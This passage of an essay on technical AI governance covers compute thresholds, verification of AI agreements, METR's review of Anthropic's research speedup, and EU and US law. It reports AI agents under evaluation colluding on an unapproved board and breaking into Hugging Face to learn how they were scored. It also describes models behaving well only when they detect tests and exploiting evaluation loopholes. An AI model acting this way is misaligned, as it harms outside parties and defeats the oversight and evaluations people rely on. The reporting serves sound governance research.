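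Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. That is 3.6 times the European threshold, so the model would have extra duties in Europe, but it is only a little over a third of the Californian threshold.

A regulator who doubts the developer's figure could try to check the parameters and tokens. An inspector with access to the finished model can count its parameters, but has to rely on the developer's records for the number of tokens. The alternative is to start from the hardware:

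operations = chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of the top speed that the chips actually reach. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and utilisation is 40%, the example takes 25 million chip-hours, or about 65 days on 16,000 chips. The regulator has to find out which chips took part, for how long and how hard they worked. Utilisation matters most near the threshold. If it could be anywhere between 30% and 50%, then 7 million chip-hours could mean 0.76 × 10²⁵ operations or 1.26 × 10²⁵, and the regulator would not know whether the developer had crossed the European line.

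*Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) reported that there was no method for verifying even that somebody was training a large model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that regulators still had no independent technical way to confirm the compute figures they received. A compute threshold therefore relies on developers to report themselves. Companies that rent out data centres already collect general information about their customers' computing, which might be enough to reveal a large training run. But a customer could split the work among several accounts or providers to avoid notice.

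Even with a perfect count of training operations, some powerful models would fall below the threshold. In a sparse model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. If each token uses just 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters, training takes a tenth of the operations, 3.6 × 10²⁴, and stays below the European threshold. The developer hasn't cheated, because training really did take fewer operations, but the model may be more capable than a regulator would expect from the count.

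Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, weakens the measure further. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it on another 10 billion tokens of a larger model's written reasoning adds less than 0.1 per cent to that total. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) notes that small models learn to reason better this way, and with less compute, than through their own trial and error. The small model benefits from the compute used to train the large one, though its own total barely changes. Reuel and colleagues considered it unclear how much of the compute used in such side processes should count.

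Developers can also use more compute after training. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering takes about a hundred times as much compute as writing 1,000. The extra reasoning may let the model solve much harder problems, but the compute doesn't count as training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the European threshold doesn't cover compute at the time of use, and neither did the 10²⁶ threshold in an American executive order that is no longer in force. The paper still describes thresholds as useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

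*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as a pragmatic proxy for risk because developers need a lot of it to train frontier models, and officials can measure it and act early. Tests for dangerous abilities, by contrast, can miss failures that nobody has thought of. The European law also lets the Commission make corrections, either by changing the threshold without a vote of the full parliament or by imposing the same duties on a model below it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could impose those duties on ESM3, a protein-design model whose training took only 10²⁴ operations. But the Commission would then have to judge what the model can do, which is harder than counting operations.

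### Checking a rival without learning its secrets

Rival states can't order each other to hand over documents the way a regulator can order a company to, and each may fear that the other's inspectors will steal its designs. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) proposes letting computer programs do much of the inspecting. Human inspectors can't be made to forget what they saw, but both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it will report only the result they agreed on.

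The method depends on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. The same data always produces the same hash, any change to the data produces a different one, and it is practically impossible to work back from the hash to the data. Suppose that countries A and B have agreed to limit the training of AI models. B could check one of A's data centres in five steps:

1. Equipment on the data centre's cables computes hashes of everything that goes in or out, and sends B only the hashes.
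2. A stores the original data.
3. B picks some of the hashes at random. A takes the matching data to a neutral data centre that both countries oversee, where new hashes confirm that A has not changed anything.
4. Computers at the neutral centre repeat the recorded work to see whether it gives the same output, and then run B's tests of whether the work was allowed.
5. B learns whether A passed, but sees none of A's data, and A does not see B's tests.

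B has good reasons to hide its tests from A. If A knew them, it could prepare computations that pass while breaking the spirit of the agreement. Tests of what a model knows about biological weapons may also contain dangerous knowledge.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device for the first step. The hardest part is stopping hidden messages. A could smuggle out the results of a secret training run by varying the exact timing of ordinary traffic, or by writing in the parts of each data packet that the sender can fill freely. The device therefore changes the timing and overwrites those parts with random numbers, which A and B generate together so that neither can choose them. It also splits the light in the optical fibre so that A can see everything sent to B and confirm that it is only hashes. With this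 design, the two countries don't have to agree on a chip that they both trust.

B can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a share p of the records is false and B checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When 0.1% are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, no matter how much traffic the data centre handles. If A falsifies only 0.01%, the same number of checks gives a 27% chance. The two countries would have to work out the smallest violation worth committing before deciding how many checks are enough.

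The device does not address data centres that B doesn't know about, or a transmitter hidden inside one that it does. The fourth step is also difficult, because AI chips do not always produce exactly the same output when they repeat a computation, and a dishonest operator could exploit that leeway. Monitoring closer to the chips would reveal more about what they are doing, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tapping individual chips as very difficult, and their traffic may be encrypted.

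Cruder checks could avoid some of these problems. Chips that train a large model together must exchange a lot of data, while chips that answer questions in text need to exchange much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests limiting the data flowing in and out of each group of chips, so that each group can still serve customers but can't train efficiently with other groups. An agreement might also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such restrictions, some aimed at finding secret projects.

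### What people have built

Some of the parts already exist. Harack describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy. The participants inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. Demonstrations like this use hardware that keeps a computation secret, such as recent Nvidia chips with confidential computing. Harack thinks that companies and AI safety institutes could use the approach at scale today, but would not trust current versions to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The organisations in the demonstration also wanted to cooperate, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work if a participant tried to cheat.

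Other teams are now working on harder cases. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot system that records the traffic of one rack of Nvidia chips and repeats the computations, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test facility where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. These descriptions come from the builders themselves, and the work is unfinished. One rack is also much smaller than the data centres Cankaya and colleagues have in mind, which hold 100,000 chips or more.

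The other tools, including the neutral data centre, are still proposals. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their device in a few months. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that government and industry build shared test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, the report behind Harack's article, concludes that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that even if inspectors know exactly which model they are looking at, evaluations can't yet reliably establish everything it can do.

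### How this differs from alignment research

Alignment researchers study whether a model does what people intend, and their methods are mainly for developers. Technical governance researchers study whether people who don't trust a developer can find out what it has done, and their tools are often for regulators, auditors, courts and other governments. An alignment method succeeds if it makes a model behave better, while a verification method has to catch developers who cheat, clear those who don't, and protect everyone's secrets. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because a developer could still run a perfectly aligned model on smuggled chips, and tracking chips perfectly would not make any model more honest.

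If interpretability researchers found a reliable way to tell from a model's internals whether it was hiding a dangerous ability, developers could use it to correct the model and inspectors could use it to check compliance with an agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares AI with the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which inspectors could tell apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. AI has no equivalent measurement, and according to the paper, interpretability is not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors would also need a more robust method than developers, who want the right answer about their own models, because a government that is breaking an agreement might train its model to fool the method.

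Some rules require more control over AI systems than current alignment methods can provide. Under Chinese regulations, companies that run recommendation algorithms must promote mainstream values and stop the spread of "negative information". Reuel, Soder and colleagues point out that training a model to follow written principles does not make it follow them every time, and that users can get around the restrictions. Better alignment methods would make it easier for companies to comply.

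### Who would do the work

In their position paper, Reuel, Soder and colleagues found similar gaps in European and American policy. The European law, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to pay attention to bias in their data, but fairness has no generally accepted technical definition. They ask AI researchers to work on the missing tools and to cooperate more closely with policymakers, because governments also lack people who understand the technology. They cite American figures from 2017, when fewer than 1% of new PhDs in AI went into government and more than 65% joined companies.

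The paper's best example comes from aviation. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, engineers at the American regulator had not fully understood the risks of the flight-control software that contributed to the crashes, so the software was classed as low-risk and escaped closer examination. An AI regulator could make the same mistake when deciding which systems are high-risk. Regulators can use outside experts, but few organisations can audit AI systems, and the bodies that write technical standards depend heavily on the industry whose duties they help to define.

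The 1% figure is hard to interpret by itself, since a government may need only a few specialists. According to the paper, there is little evidence on how well prepared governments are. International inspection, however, would take a lot of staff. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies disarmament, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that, besides engineers, verification needs people who know how to design institutions. Fellowships are one way to bring researchers into government.

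A shortage of researchers can leave whole subjects uncovered. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026), presented at a workshop on technical AI governance, reports a search for studies that test AI on tasks such as diplomacy, sanctions and military decisions. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, and examined the 1,370 most promising with the help of language models. Only 12 papers qualified. Five tested AI on real foreign-policy questions, such as whether language models escalate conflicts in war games, and seven used strategy games such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*. Almost all of this work was assessment, and very little of it addressed the other five capacities.

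One reason is that foreign policy is hard to test. Governments keep the most useful data secret, they often disagree about what counts as success, and a decision's effects may take years to appear. Pozniak and Sania suggest testing AI on smaller tasks, such as spotting signs of escalation, and leaving the decisions to people.

Their count could be too low. They checked 500 of the rejected records for missed papers and found nothing relevant, but even if those 500 were a random sample, up to about 0.6% of the rejected records, or roughly 470, could still be relevant. Even several hundred papers would be few for a field where mistakes can lead to war. Governments may also run secret tests, but these do not help outsiders judge whether the systems are safe.

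### Tools without political will

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). But governments may lack the desire to use such tools. The American compute threshold disappeared because the government revoked the order that set it, not because engineers had failed to measure compute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states accepted expensive and intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. There is less sign of such agreement on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Wyckoff, 2026) describes China's ambition to build alternative international institutions.

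The sceptic is right that a tool cannot make a government want an agreement. Bucknall made a similar point when presenting the taxonomy in a 2024 talk, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, describing technical governance as strictly in the service of political and other solutions. But distrust can also keep governments from wanting an agreement. Asked in an interview about pausing dangerous AI development, US vice president JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. Verification could remove that doubt about China.

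*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that two rivals can sustain a pause if, for each of them, the benefits of cooperating outweigh the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating. As with the alignment tax, there are two ways to meet this condition: better tools reduce the burden, and a stronger belief in the danger raises the benefits. Such tools are therefore most valuable when governments are somewhat worried, but achieve nothing if governments see no benefit in a pause.

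The condition also gets harder to meet over time. Computing power keeps growing while official development is paused, so a secret project could reach the level where development stopped faster, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last until month 18.9. That number depends on assumptions about how fast compute grows and how far ahead the leader is, but the problem applies to any pause that leaves chip production running. The Oxford report expects verification tools to take a few years to build. If governments wait for an agreement before they start, the agreement could collapse before the tools are ready.

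## How test results become company rules and law

Verification tools can show whether a developer has followed a rule, but someone first has to write one precise enough to check. Many rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, rely on evaluations. These are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. If a result is worrying enough, the developer must take a precaution it might otherwise have skipped.

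### From a feared harm to a penalty

One fear is that a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so researchers test a substitute. They might ask 80 people without laboratory training to plan a difficult but harmless biological procedure, giving half of them the chatbot and the other half only a search engine. If 10 of the 40 chatbot users succeed and 4 of the other 40 do, the chatbot has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, from 10% to 25%.

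A duty begins when a test result reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 10 points, the developer of a chatbot that reaches it might have to block questions about dangerous pathogens before release. An outside assessor then tries to get past the blocks, and a regulator can fine the developer if the blocks don't work.

| Step | What technical researchers supply | What is a political choice |
|---|---|---|
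| Feared harm | Evidence that it could happen, and how | Which harms deserve a rule |
| Evaluation | A test, its error rate, and reasons to think it predicts the harm | Who runs the test and who pays |
| Threshold | An estimate of the risk at each possible result | How much risk is acceptable |
| Duty | Safeguards, and an estimate of their cost | Who bears the cost, and whether release has to wait |
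| Check | Methods of inspection | How much inspectors may see, and what the public learns |
| Sanction | An account of what went wrong | How large the penalty is, and who imposes it |

With only 40 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be anything from zero to about 30 points. A statistician can calculate that range, but whether the developer should act on the middle of it or the top is a policy decision that no experiment can settle. Companies have already faced this choice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several of them released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

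### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published commitment to take set precautions when its models reach set thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI raises the fear that each model will help build a better one until people can no longer understand or control what happens inside the company.

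*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic could meet this threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, does not seem close to that. The other is to observe or expect its models to improve twice as fast, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have without significant help from AI. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring people and buying chips alone would not be enough, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

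Researchers can become more productive without speeding up improvement by the same amount. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may find nothing useful.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, study its internal data. METR staff did the work from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although it used Anthropic's models for free.

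*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also saw scores for unreleased models. These scores matter because a model can speed up research inside a company long before the public hears of it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares that evidence with other estimates of how much faster work had become.

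| Basis of the estimate | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Staff's impression of their own speed at work, from informal polls | About 12 |

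The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to treat test difficulty. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR treated the staff emoji polls as very loose evidence.

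METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. This would be enough under Anthropic's policy, which requires only a substantial contribution from AI.

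METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check it. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and tell readers which ones depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the safety policy at Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR did not endorse the redactions, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

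Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of how to speed up AI research could well speed up a competitor's. But it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR had faced fewer restrictions earlier in the year, when it assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. So outside assessment can give the public more evidence than it did in this case, though details of a company's research methods may be more sensitive than those of its safeguards.

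### The August report and the November filing

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2x. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

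In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the November assessment and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

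The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so it doesn't show that Anthropic concealed a clear breach. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic published a figure on the reassuring side of the threshold and left out its own doubts. METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

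Zinner compares three versions of the documents that Anthropic had to file before selling shares, in which the company's position changed. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

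Such a rule should include expectations because benchmark scores can show that research has sped up only after the company has done the research. But a rule based on expectations depends on forecasts, and outsiders can't examine Anthropic's. The filing does not specify which future models it refers to, how much Anthropic expects them to speed up research, or when.

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. It also plans further risk reports with outside review, and systematic alignment assessments that combine interpretability with attempts to make models misbehave. Governance here feeds directly back into alignment research, since a company rule now calls for these assessments. The policy also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that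 it cannot commit to following them on its own.

Meeting the threshold therefore obliges Anthropic to do more monitoring and research, but not to slow down, and it has a financial incentive not to. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. An announcement that AI is about to double its pace may thus attract investors as well as worry them. One advantage of the prospectus over a policy page is that American law lets investors sue over misleading statements in it.

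### The European code of practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act makes several of these steps legal duties. Developers of models above the compute threshold must test them with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming. They must also reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft.

A code of practice for general-purpose models supplies details that the Act lacks. Independent experts led the drafting, and around a thousand companies, academics, campaigners and others took part. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Another group's vice-chairs were Anka Reuel, who helped map the open problems in technical AI governance, and Markus Anderljung, who had helped survey machine-learning researchers in 2019. The Commission received the final text in July 2025.

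The safety chapter lists four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. For each, the developer describes levels of risk in advance, tests the model, and explains to the European AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer should normally bring in independent evaluators, but it may proceed without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

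The code addresses alignment mainly as part of the risk of losing control of AI. Developers have to consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, including whether it deceives people, seeks power or resists changes to its goals. They also have to design tests so that a model is less likely to hide what it can do. But the code does not set a score at which a model counts as aligned, because researchers have not agreed on a measure that could support one. The developer proposes how much misalignment is acceptable and the AI Office can object, so the two of them decide the limit without a public vote.

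Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that signs can use it to show compliance with the Act, and one that doesn't has to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

The duties began in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. After four months, it is too early to tell how strict the Commission will be. Few people in government have the skills to test frontier models. METR says it provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, so some of the same specialists now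 help both the developers and their regulator.

### State laws and federal bills

California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains their thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

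This last provision makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company still decides what to promise. A developer that sets a low threshold takes on more legal risk than one that sets a high threshold, so the law may encourage vague or lenient frameworks. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons. A $1 million penalty is small for companies that spend billions on computing, so embarrassment may deter them more than the fine.

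New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers were deciding how much power to give the state over model releases, not responding to a new evaluation.

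*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. None of them is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Both bills would have independent organisations test the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also require developers to meet government standards and make them liable for unintended actions by their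 models that harm third parties.

The SAFE AI Act would also let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. To enforce a growth limit, officials would need to measure the growth, as METR tried to do at Anthropic. If the legal limit were 1.5 times the old pace, METR's main estimate of 1.9 would look like a breach, but its estimate of 1.4 would not. The developer would hire lawyers to defend the lower estimate, and whether it could keep working would depend on technical disagreements that evaluators now discuss in appendices.

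Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the Act's biggest problem. Whether the Act will pass is also uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

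Still, lawmakers' proposals on overriding state laws have changed a lot in six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

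Developers are trying to influence the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent. A company with a strict policy of its own may still prefer a weak law, because a strict law limits what the company can decide for itself.

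The White House is moving faster than Congress. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A developer that can pick and dismiss its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an evaluation caused harm when some of the AI agents OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face's computers. METR investigated how the agents behaved and worked together, and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, not to steal the answers.

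No threshold had required OpenAI to stop before the break-in, which it called a "warning shot". A test of hacking skill measures what an agent can do when asked to hack, but the agents attacked a real company that was not part of the task. They also acted as a group, which an evaluation of one agent would have missed.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. An outside account of what the agents did lets a court examine more than the company's own version of events, though the timing of the suit does not prove that METR's findings led to it.

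A lawsuit can address harms that no rule anticipated. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the break-in fits the definition. A court can decide whether an attack was foreseeable by asking the simpler question of what a careful developer would have known and done.

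Published alignment research can raise the standard of care that a court expects, even where no legislature has acted. In February 2026, five months before the break-in, Bengio and colleagues reported that it was becoming more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. California could cite such findings as evidence that OpenAI should have expected trouble, while OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test is very different from hundreds of agents attacking another company. The possibility of research being used as evidence in this way strengthens the worry of Delaney and colleagues that companies will avoid research that shows they knew about a danger.

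Lawsuits have serious limits as a safeguard. California sued four months after the break-in, and a judgment may take years. Courts normally act after harm has occurred, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Where the route breaks

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well whenever it notices signs of a test, such as an unrealistically simple office or a fictional company, its developer could run ten thousand tests and learn only how it behaves when it notices those signs. More realistic tests help. Interpretability might also help, if researchers could find and suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test. But if a regulator writes today's test into law, developers have a fixed target, and models may learn about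 the test from published descriptions.

A test can also stop distinguishing between models, or measure the wrong thing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic then had to rely more on trends and judgement. Even a perfect measure of how much AI speeds up research would measure danger only indirectly, because the feared harm is that people lose control of the research. A company with good oversight working at twice the old pace might be safer than a careless one working at the old pace.

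Developers hold most of the evidence. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies have been the main source of information about the technology's risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. METR's access depended on an invitation, and a company with something to hide can choose not to invite evaluators. Even a cooperative developer may not know about a problem. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that screens requests for dangerous content. Placing government evaluators inside companies would reduce the dependence on invitations, but the public might not see any more than it does now.

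Finally, a safety policy binds only the company that adopts it. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that such policies control one organisation's decisions well but do little to prepare several organisations to respond together when prevention fails. A company that slows down also bears the whole burden of doing so, even though everyone shares the benefit. Some policies wrongly respond to this by allowing weaker safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them, so one careless company could loosen the rules for a careful one.

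Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits this account. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, while METR was finding that improvement in Anthropic's own models had sped up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would deliberately slow down only if the whole industry did. A company that sincerely wanted a slowdown and expected its rivals to ignore one would act this way, though a sceptic could call it hypocrisy.

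Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself. Developers, cloud companies, government agencies and operators of power grids and other infrastructure would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. It could reward good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power, and companies might put up money they would lose if they failed to act.

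The proposal borrows from the older fields of public health and nuclear safety. The International Health Regulations require member countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear accidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. AI incidents are harder to classify, and companies have reasons to resist precise plans, which may oblige them to act on a false alarm and leave them less freedom in dealing with regulators and competitors.

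Mengesha also cites experiments based on climate change, in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a disaster. When players don't know where the disaster threshold lies, investment collapses, even among people who understand the stakes and want to cooperate. Companies could use a registry to see what the others intend to do, but they would still need better evaluations to learn at what point AI becomes dangerous. By improving those evaluations, alignment researchers can make cooperation easier without drafting rules themselves.

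### Acting on imperfect measures

If governments and companies wait for better tests, models will keep improving in the meantime, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The case for acting now is that even a test that is wrong quite often can improve decisions, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that 10 out of every 100 new models are dangerous. Delaying a model long enough to fix it causes a loss of 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 8. Delaying a model is then worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1/8, or 12.5%. With no test, each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the developer releases all of them and society loses 10 × 8, or 80 units. If the developer delayed all of them, society would lose 100.

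A mediocre test might catch 7 of the 10 dangerous models but also flag 18 of the 90 safe ones. Of the 25 flagged models, 28% are dangerous, so delaying them is worthwhile. The delays cause a loss of 25 units and the three missed models cause a loss of 24, for a total of 49. The test misclassifies 21 of the 100 models but still reduces the total loss by more than a third.

The argument fails if the test is bad enough. If models learn to recognise the test and it catches only 2 of the 10 dangerous ones, with as many false alarms as before, the losses are 20 units from delays and 64 from missed models, and the total of 84 is worse than having no test. With these numbers, the test has to catch at least 26% of dangerous models to be worth using. A regulator who does not know the detection rate can't tell whether the rule helps, so research on how often tests miss known dangers is as valuable as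 research on new tests. The example assumes that nobody becomes less careful because a model has passed. If a pass leads a company to drop other precautions, the test has to be even better.

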